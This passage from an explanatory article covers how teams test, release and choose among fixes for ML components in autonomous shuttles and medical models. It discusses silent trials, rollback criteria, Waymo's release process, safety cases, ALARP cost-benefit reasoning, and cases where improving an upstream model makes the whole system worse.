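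Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the problem for planners in *ContinualDrive*. In 12 training runs, they updated a learned planner called PlanTF with new recorded drives, then compared each final version with the original. Six versions planned paths closer to the human driver's on recordings, but all 12 scored lower in simulation, although some of the drops were small enough to be chance. A team that approved every version with a smaller path error would have released six planners that scored worse in simulation than the original.

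Average scores also hid many changes. In one set of runs, a typical update reversed the pass or fail result in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the training group, while the overall pass rate fell by at most six percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore recommend counting the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails. Two training runs that differed only in their random seed gave different results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios, so a team needs to know how much of the change is ordinary variation.

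Testing on a small set of scenarios can miss a decline. Two updated versions of another planner showed no clear change on 56 scenarios, but on 630 they scored 0.820 and 0.829, against 0.851 for the original.

Replay is more informative if it checks for collisions and progress instead of distance from a human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight driving systems. A score based on collisions and progress ranked them in nearly the same order as simulated driving did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the system with the best collision score on recordings came fifth in simulation, which the researchers attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight systems are also too few to show that the score would catch one bad update.

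Simulators introduce their own errors. *ReCast*, a driving-simulation paper unrelated to the agent study of the same name, found that one planner's results changed depending on how the simulator drew other vehicles. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends using both real recordings and a simulation in which other road users react.

### Silent trials in hospitals

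Medical researchers call shadow running a silent trial. The model makes predictions about current patients, but their clinicians do not see the predictions.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On held-out images from the original collection, the model scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It detected 92 per cent of obstructed kidneys and correctly identified 69 per cent of the others as unobstructed.

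The team then ran the model silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. The score fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

The main cause of the low score was the image format. The training images were JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the score rose to 0.84. They had suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51 with the PNG files, and to 0.85 with the JPEGs.

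Because they had used the first trial to repair the model, they needed new patients to test the repair. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91 to 0.92. It detected at least 97 per cent of obstructed kidneys but correctly ruled out obstruction in only 52 to 54 per cent of the others, a smaller share than in the laboratory.

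Most live models do not fail this badly. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside electronic medical records, reports that 12 models generally scored several percentage points lower in a silent trial than on past records. One possible reason is that some archived hospital data were not available when the live model needed them. In *From prediction to practice*, the score of a model that predicted missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 13 months and 5,882 appointments.

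A silent trial cannot show whether patients do better once clinicians see the predictions, because a doctor might trust a wrong prediction or ignore a correct one. Measuring that effect requires a trial in which clinicians use the model.

### Which steps supply enough encounters?

If $n$ independent encounters pass without a failure, the earlier bound rules out failure rates above about $3/n$ at 95 per cent confidence. The table applies this bound to the shuttle, using invented amounts of testing.

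| Step | Encounters | Highest failure rate still possible after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Replay of one year's recordings | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Simulation | 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000, if the simulator is accurate |
| Shadow running, one shuttle for three months | 2,500 | 1 in 830 |
| Supervised trial, one shuttle for four weeks | 770 | 1 in 260 |
| Limited release, two shuttles for three months | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
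| Wider release, ten shuttles for a year | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

Labelled recordings can provide the 3,000 clean encounters needed to show that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. The whole shuttle's collision rate needs 24,000, which only simulation and the wider release can provide, so direct evidence for that rate comes after the public is using the new version. Night-time encounters, which matter most for this change, are even scarcer.

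Real fleets have the same difficulty measuring death rates. Koopman estimates in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that a company needs about 300 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles are no deadlier than human drivers, who cause roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At 50,000 rides a week and five miles a ride, that would have taken Waymo 23 years. In a January 2026 filing to a California regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week, which reduces the time to about two and a half years if rides are still five miles long.

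Koopman's calculation assumes that no software update adds a defect. If a company drives 2 million miles a week and replaces its software every six weeks (a hypothetical interval), each version covers only 12 million miles. To count the earlier miles, the company has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones, which is what it was trying to show.

### Pass, stop and rollback criteria

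A team should write down its criteria before each step begins, because after months of work on a new detector it will be tempted to excuse a disappointing result. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes that the team first check the system against fixed requirements and reject it without further evaluation if it fails any of them. If the system meets them all, the team estimates how likely and how severe its remaining failures are and compares the result with a tolerable level of risk.

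For the shuttle, a fixed requirement might be that the new detector finds every wheelchair user in a set of test scenes. A pass criterion for shadow running could be that the new detector finds at least half of the people the old one missed, and misses no more than one in 1,000 of those the old one found. The team needs another source, such as the emergency brake's log, to identify people both detectors missed.

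A stop criterion ends a trial early, for example after any contact with a person. A rollback criterion tells the operator when to restore the old version. Suppose the brake stopped for missed people nine times a year with the old detector, and the team expects 4.5 stops with the new one. It decides to roll back if one shuttle records four or more such stops in its first three months. If stops occur independently at a steady rate, the rule has these chances of triggering a rollback:

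| True rate with the new detector | Chance of rollback within three months |
|---|---|
| 4.5 stops a year, as planned | 3% |
| 9 a year, no better than before | 19% |
| 30 a year, much worse | 94% |

The rule would detect a disaster quickly, but it usually wouldn't detect that the change had achieved nothing. The team needs to monitor for longer to find that out.

Going back to the old version can be hard. If the engineers have since retrained the predictor on the new detector's lists, the old detector may no longer work well with it, so they have to store and restore the two together. The old version also has the fault that prompted the change. Restricting the service is sometimes quicker. Waymo imposed its weather and map restrictions on the day of the flooded-road incident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

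### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can include a plan for future changes when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

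The FDA issued an earlier final version in December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current version dates from August 2025. It also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The manufacturer of a kidney model might plan to retrain it for new ultrasound machines, and specify the test images and the lowest acceptable detection rate. A plan limited to those machines would not cover using the model on adults. An outside reviewer examines the plan before anyone knows the results, so the manufacturer can't quietly relax its criteria afterwards. But the manufacturer still runs the later tests itself, and tests under a plan that omitted file formats could have missed the fault Kwong and colleagues found.

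### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12 criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a version of its driving system is ready for the road. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies these criteria to software updates that affect safety, as well as to new areas and vehicles.

Some of Waymo's criteria concern performance. The company compares the system with a model of an attentive human driver in conflicts that other road users start. It also predicts collisions per million miles at each level of severity, using real collisions and simulations of how near misses could have ended. It then compares these rates with those of human drivers and its own earlier releases. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and vehicles that stop where they shouldn't. The rest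 include checks that the company has completed its hazard analyses, resolved known faults and kept monitoring vehicles in service.

Specialists recommend targets before each evaluation, a steering committee reviews them, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The board can also limit the release to certain weather or cities, set a maximum mileage and roll it out gradually. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

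In a talk a year before this paper, the safety researcher Koopman (2024) criticised the industry for operating without mandatory independent technical oversight, and urged companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo has since published its criteria, which meets part of that demand. But the paper leaves out the numerical targets, and Waymo's own staff set them, judge the results and review the safety case. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after they have agreed on what to measure. Until then, outsiders can check whether the process is sensible, but they can't confirm that a particular release passed.

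Waymo's August 2025 software introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall, so the tests before its release either missed the fault or did not prevent the release. Without the targets and results, outsiders cannot tell which. After the repair, Waymo's safety chief claimed that the vehicles now performed "better than human drivers" around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The later incidents that led the regulator to review the recall do not disprove this, because they are a count and not a rate per bus encountered, but Waymo would need to publish that rate to support its claim.

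An operator can withdraw part of a release, as Waymo did with motorway driving. The company restricted it in May 2026 while working on the construction-zone fault. In November, California barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's motorways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo then halted motorway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

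### Connecting the evidence to a safety argument

A safety case explains why a new detector is safe enough, which test reports alone do not. It states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for building safety cases for learned components. The method, developed at the University of York, combines reusable outlines for the arguments with a process for producing the evidence during development. The argument has to justify the component's safety within the complete system, so a good score for the detector alone is not enough.

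The shuttle team's main claim might be that the new detector makes the shuttle safer on its present route. The table lists possible supporting claims and doubts that could undermine them.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer people at night | Held-out test | The test streets also appear in the training images |
| The predictor and planner work with its lists | Replay and simulation | Simulated people are easier to detect than real ones |
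| It works on live data | Shadow running | The run took place only in summer |
| Any remaining fault will come to light before it does much harm | Limited release, monitoring and a rehearsed rollback | The brake's log does not record every near miss |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls such doubts "argument defeaters" and provides templates for them, along with a template for systems that change over time. The team has to answer each doubt or weaken the claim. For example, if the shadow run covered only summer, the team can repeat it in winter or release the detector for summer use only. When the team later retrains the detector, it can use the table to find which evidence is out of date.

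### Does staged release experiment on the public?

In the talk, Koopman also objected on ethical grounds that companies impose the risk of testing on vulnerable people now in return for safety they hope to achieve later. Unlike passengers, who can decline to board the shuttle, pedestrians who cross its route have not agreed to take part in a trial.

Defenders can reply that some failures are too rare to find any other way. As the table of encounters shows, a company could never release anything if it first had to prove a very low collision rate on real streets. Releasing in steps also limits the damage from a bad version. Suppose the new detector doubles the shuttle's collision rate from 1.25 to 2.5 in 10,000 encounters. In three months, two shuttles would cause about 0.6 extra collisions, while a fleet of ten would cause about three.

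People outside the trial also face risks, because human drivers hit pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's own figures that its vehicles have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. It adds that two independent analyses support the claim that the vehicles are safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can collect evidence about them sooner.

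This is a good reply to anyone who wants all testing on public roads to stop. It is a weaker defence of a particular update, because a fleet can have fewer crashes on average while a new version puts children near school buses at greater risk. It also doesn't justify using public roads to find faults that a replay or a silent trial would have found. The need for public testing is not a reason for the company alone to decide when a version is ready, or to keep its targets private.

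A stepped release also exposes people in the first city to each new version before anyone knows how it performs in service, although Favarò and colleagues write that Waymo does not divide its mileage between cities with the aim of disfavouring any of them. The shuttle's operator could at least start on the stretch with the fewest parked vehicles, tell residents about the trial and publish the criteria for ending it.

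## How does a team choose among the fixes, and why can a fix make the system worse?

By now the shuttle's engineers have a list of possible repairs and enough money for one or two. They could retrain the detector, improve the predictor or give the emergency brake a better sensor. The choice depends on how many collisions each repair would prevent, how long it would take and what it would cost. The engineers also have to check that the repair helps the whole shuttle, because improving one stage sometimes makes the system worse.

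### The fixes on the shuttle's numbers

In the cheaper design, where the brake shares the detector's camera, the shuttle has 8.25 collisions a year. The costs and delays below are invented, like the collision figures. The last column includes collisions that happen while the team is working on the repair.

| Repair | Collisions a year afterwards | Cost a year | Delay | Collisions over three years |
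|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25 | — | — | 24.75 |
| Halve the predictor's errors | 8.125 | £50,000 | 4 months | 24.4 |
| Halve the detector's errors | 4.25 | £300,000 | 9 months | 15.75 |
| Separate sensor for the brake | 1.25 | £60,000 | 3 months | 5.5 |

Improving the predictor costs little but prevents almost no collisions, because the planner already catches nearly all of the predictor's errors. The separate sensor restores the 90 per cent catch rate and prevents far more collisions than a better detector would, at a fifth of the cost. This result does not depend on precise figures, since halving the detector's misses would be the better repair only if the new sensor caught fewer than 60 per cent of those misses.

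The choice is much closer if the brake had its own sensor from the start. The shuttle then has 1.25 collisions a year, and the team can reduce them to 0.75 either by halving the detector's errors or by raising the brake's catch rate from 90 to 95 per cent. Each fix alone prevents 0.5 collisions a year, but both together prevent only 0.75, leaving 0.5, because the better brake would have caught some of the misses that the better detector prevents.

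Small changes in the inputs break this tie. With ten misses a year and a present catch rate of $c$, a better detector that halves the misses prevents $5(1-c)$ collisions a year, while a better brake that adds five percentage points to the catch rate always prevents 0.5. The two are equal only at $c = 0.9$. The better detector prevents twice as many collisions as the better brake if the true catch rate is 80 per cent, but half as many if it is 95 per cent. Halving the predictor's errors would also prevent 0.5 collisions a year if the planner catches 98 per cent of them instead of 99.5. The team should measure the catch rates by fault injection before it pays for any of the three fixes.

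These figures also hold only if retraining removes caught and uncaught misses in equal proportion. If it mostly removed misses in daytime rain, nearly all of which the brake catches, collisions would hardly fall. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports a similar pattern in deployed models. On one dataset, error fell by 2.5 per cent after an update, but there was no net improvement on the cases that every model in the comparison got wrong.

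### The order of preference among controls

Safety engineers also rank the measures for reducing risk. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, lists five kinds, from most to least effective. The shuttle examples are not from the standard.

| Kind of measure | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design | Run on a fenced-off track |
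| Change the design to make harm rarer or less severe | Halve the speed, or retrain the detector |
| Add engineered features or devices | Give the emergency brake its own sensor |
| Add warning devices | Sound an alarm for the attendant when someone is close |
| Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Tell the attendant to watch the road |

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide to workplace hazards from the US public-health agency, has a similar list and says that the measures near the top work without much human action. The US standard advises against relying only on the last kind of measure where an accident could kill or seriously injure someone. Uber came close to relying only on that kind in Tempe, where Volvo's automatic braking was off and one operator's attention was the main protection if the system missed a pedestrian.

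For the shuttle with the shared camera, giving the brake its own sensor should rank above retraining the detector, although a literal reading of the standard's order would reverse them. Teams following the standard should also estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, and consider cost and feasibility, so the order is a starting point and doesn't replace the calculation. Retraining probably belongs below the other design changes anyway, because its benefit is an average over many cases and the next retraining could undo it, whereas a speed limiter works the same way every day.

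The order is most useful at the design stage, when, according to CDC, eliminating or substituting a hazard may be simplest and cheapest. Adding a separate brake sensor to a shuttle's design costs a company much less than refitting a fleet.

### How much further must the risk fall?

British law requires employers to reduce many risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive's guide *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Employers must adopt a safety measure unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it takes more money, time or trouble than its benefits are worth.

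The courts have not said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. HSE's principles for cost–benefit analysis mention rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors use: costs of up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public, three times for risks to workers and ten times for high risks to the public.

Suppose that preventing one collision is worth £150,000, another invented figure. Starting with the shared camera, the team makes three repairs in turn.

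| Repair | Collisions prevented a year | Benefit a year | Cost a year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor for the brake | 7 | £1,050,000 | £60,000 | 0.06 |
| Then raise its catch rate to 95% | 0.5 | £75,000 | £120,000 | 1.6 |
| Then halve the detector's errors | 0.25 | £37,500 | £300,000 | 8 |

The operator would have to make the first two repairs even if the risk counted as low, but the third only if it counted as high. A shuttle that still hits someone every 16 months is hard to call low-risk, so the operator would have a weak case for stopping after two repairs.

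The order of the repairs affects the result. If the team had halved the detector's errors first, it would have prevented four collisions a year, and the cost would have been only half the benefit. The team therefore has to recalculate after every repair.

HSE does not let a cost–benefit analysis decide the matter alone or override established good practice. If an independent sensor for emergency brakes is good practice in the industry, the operator should fit one without waiting for a calculation. HSE also expects employers to vary their assumptions, especially when they use the analysis to argue against a measure. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the employer's own savings reduce the cost side of the comparison. SHP, a British health and safety magazine, reports that Lord Mance criticised the requirement of gross disproportion in a later case, *Baker*.

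### Better depth estimates, worse detection

The CDC warns that a substitute can bring new risks, which engineers should compare with the old ones. Kästner and colleagues write that in ordinary software, correcting one component should never make the system less correct, though it may expose bugs already present in others. Correcting a learned stage, however, can make the system worse. When Nushi and colleagues corrected the captioning system's detector, some captions got worse, though nobody had retrained the later stages to use the corrected word lists.

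Retraining does not always solve the problem. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes "self-defeating improvements", in which a new upstream model does better on its own test but a downstream model does worse, even after engineers retrain it on the new model's output.

To explain how this happens, they split the downstream stage's error into three parts. Let $L$ be its actual error and $L^*$ the lowest error that any system could achieve on the task. $L_v$ is the lowest error possible for a downstream stage that receives the output of upstream model $v$, and $L_{v,H}$ is the lowest that the chosen type of downstream model could reach with that output. Then

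$$L - L^* = \underbrace{(L_v - L^*)}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{(L_{v,H} - L_v)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(L - L_{v,H})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

If $L$ rises after an upstream improvement, at least one of the three parts must have grown.

The upstream part grows when the new output is better on average but worse in the ways that matter downstream. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, which makes its output useless to a later stage that has to distinguish breeds.

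The approximation part of the error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the upstream model places points on a plane and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. A new upstream model places the points more accurately, but the true boundary between the classes is curved, so the line separates them less well than before.

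The estimation part grows when the downstream model could use the better output but has too few examples to learn how. On the shuttle, a new detector might report each person's posture as well as position. The predictor could benefit from knowing posture, but not if only a few hundred of its training examples show someone about to run.

When a downstream stage uses two upstream models, the best version of one depends on the other. If their errors cancel out, correcting only one model can make the downstream stage's results worse. An improved model may also start to give the same answers as the other, so the downstream stage no longer gets independent information from each.

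### The experiment on street scenes

Wu and colleagues tested this on KITTI, a public collection of street recordings. Their system uses two side-by-side cameras. A learned model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far the same point shifts between the two images. A fixed routine converts the disparities into a three-dimensional point cloud, and separate learned models detect cars and pedestrians in it.

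The researchers trained the disparity model in two ways, first to minimise errors in depth and then to minimise errors in disparity. The second version did better on their chosen test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. They retrained the detectors for each version and measured average precision, a detection score where higher is better. The last column uses the true depths.

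| Detector | Original depth model | Improved depth model | True depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth hardly changed when the researchers judged positions in three dimensions, but it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when they judged positions from above.

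The last column shows how oracle substitution can mislead a team. Perfect depths would have raised every score by at least 19 points, which would have been a good reason to work on the depth model. But a real repair only brings the depths closer to perfect, and this one lowered most of the scores.

The reason lies in where the new model improved. The original model's disparity error was 1.32 within 20 metres and about 1.11 beyond. The new model's was about 1.2 at every distance, which is better nearby and worse far away. The overall average improved because most of the measured points were close. Depth $z$ is a camera constant $C$ divided by disparity $d$, so a small disparity error $\Delta d$ changes the depth by about

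$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{C}\,\Delta d$$

The same disparity error therefore causes four times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 20. Most cars in the recordings were fairly far away, so Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in car detection to the upstream part of the error. They did not test this explanation.

The researchers did test their explanation for pedestrians. Their pedestrian evaluation counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depths were more accurate, so the upstream part of the error had probably shrunk. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier points for distant people may have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed people beyond 20 metres from the training data, switching from the original depths to the new ones raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's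 from 44.10 to 46.14.

This only undid the damage to Point-RCNN, whose score of 34.20 is still just below its original 34.42. Frustum PointNet ended about three points above its original score. Neither detector was trained on distant pedestrians any longer, which might be acceptable for a shuttle that can stop within five metres, but not for a car on a fast road.

The experiment covers one dataset and one change to one model, and the paper reports scores without ranges. The one-point losses for cars could partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The seven-point loss for pedestrians is harder to explain that way, especially since a change chosen to test its cause reversed it. The study shows that an upstream improvement can make the system worse even when the downstream stages are retrained, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

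### Testing the whole chain for lost successes

An average score can hide cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, as the tests of updated planners showed. Engineers call these cases negative flips. The most dependable way to find them is to run both versions of the complete system on the same cases.

*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) counts negative flips, cases that worked before a change and fail after it, in a question-answering chain where a retriever finds passages and a language model answers from them. The change was to replace BM25, an older retriever that matches keywords, with each of three neural retrievers. On one collection of 3,452 questions, the neural retriever E5 raised the number with a relevant passage in the first ten from 1,600 to 2,959, gaining 1,422 questions and losing 63. When the retrievers could return only one passage, the neural ones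 lost between 8.6 and 37.5 per cent of BM25's successes, depending on the retriever and the collection, even though each did better than BM25 overall.

The researchers then checked whether these losses changed the final answer on another collection. Of 424 losses across the three retrievers, 76 (18 per cent) turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 20 of 424 cases in a sample where the new retriever still found a relevant passage. Most losses did no harm because the language model was already answering those questions wrongly. Where it had been right, its answer became wrong in 76 of 79 cases. These results come from one language model and one set of questions, but they show why a team has to count flips in the system's final result as well as in the changed stage.

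For the shuttle, the final result is a collision, a near miss or a safe trip. The engineers would retrain the predictor on the new detector's lists before comparing the two versions.

### Training a new version to keep old successes

A team can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an approach by Xie and colleagues, who train the new model to be as accurate as possible while limiting its negative flips:

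$$\min\ \text{error of the new model} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{negative flip rate} \le c$$

In practice, they replace the strict limit with distillation, which rewards the new model for giving answers like the old one's. Distillation can also copy the old model's mistakes. Positive-congruent training, which Wu and colleagues suggested but did not test, reduces this problem by focusing on cases the old model got right.

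*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on ImageNet after new object categories were added to a classifier. With ordinary retraining, 9.15 per cent of test images from the original categories became negative flips. Versions of positive-congruent training reduced this to between 7.24 and 8.09 per cent. The paper's own method, which learns from both the old model and a separately trained new one, reduced it to 6.09 per cent. Its overall error was almost the same as that of ordinary retraining (32.76 against 32.88 per cent).

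Cutting the flips by a third without losing accuracy is useful, but two-thirds remained. The test also used single classifiers with no later stage, so it can't show whether a pipeline would have fewer accidents.

### Keeping the old version, and agreeing on what outputs mean

A team can also preserve old successes by running the old model alongside the new one. In Irankhah and Arif's study, passing on both retrievers' passages prevented every retrieval loss but could double the amount of text to read. Merging the two lists without lengthening the result prevented most losses, though on some collections it also gave up part of the new retriever's gain. Similarly, the shuttle could brake if either detector reports a person. It would still respond to everyone the old detector found, but it would have more false alarms and need more computing.

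The team could save computation by using the old model only on cases where it would succeed and the new one is likely to fail, but those cases are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares possible signals for predicting them when a language model is updated. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, differences between the two models' probabilities more often added useful information. No signal was best for every update, and Sheng and Lu describe their system for switching back to the old model as a proof of concept.

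Wu and colleagues also propose making the connection between stages stricter, for example by calibrating the upstream model's outputs. Suppose the shuttle's planner ignores anyone with a confidence score below 0.5. If a new detector finds more people but gives lower scores, the planner could ignore people it used to avoid. If both detectors are calibrated, a score of 0.5 means the same thing for each. Wu and colleagues did not test this remedy, and it might not have prevented the losses in their own system, which came from errors at particular distances. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an industrial guide, recommends that the team responsible for a downstream model monitor the distribution of the inputs it receives from another model. Monitoring could show that scores had dropped, but not whether the drop was dangerous.

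People can also be downstream of a model. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) credits Bansal and colleagues with pointing out that people and a model can work less well together after the model is updated. For example, a shuttle attendant who has learned that the old detector performs poorly in rain may watch closely in rain and relax on dry evenings. If the new detector is better in rain but worse at dusk, the attendant will watch at the wrong times until someone explains the change.

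### A short decision procedure

1. For each hazard, estimate the yearly harm from each stage and list the possible repairs, including repairs to safeguards and connections between stages.
2. Look first for measures that remove the hazard, and for faults that could disable a stage and its safeguard together.
3. Calculate the harm left by each repair over a fixed period, including the time it takes to finish. Restrict the service meanwhile if the present risk is too high.
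4. Repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible inputs. If the best repair changes, measure the input responsible before spending the money.
5. Make the best repair, retrain the stages that depend on it, and compare the old and new systems on the same cases. Investigate every dangerous case that only the old system handled safely.
6. If the new system passes, release it in steps and keep the complete old version ready.
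7. Recalculate the remaining risk, and continue until the cost of every further repair is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.
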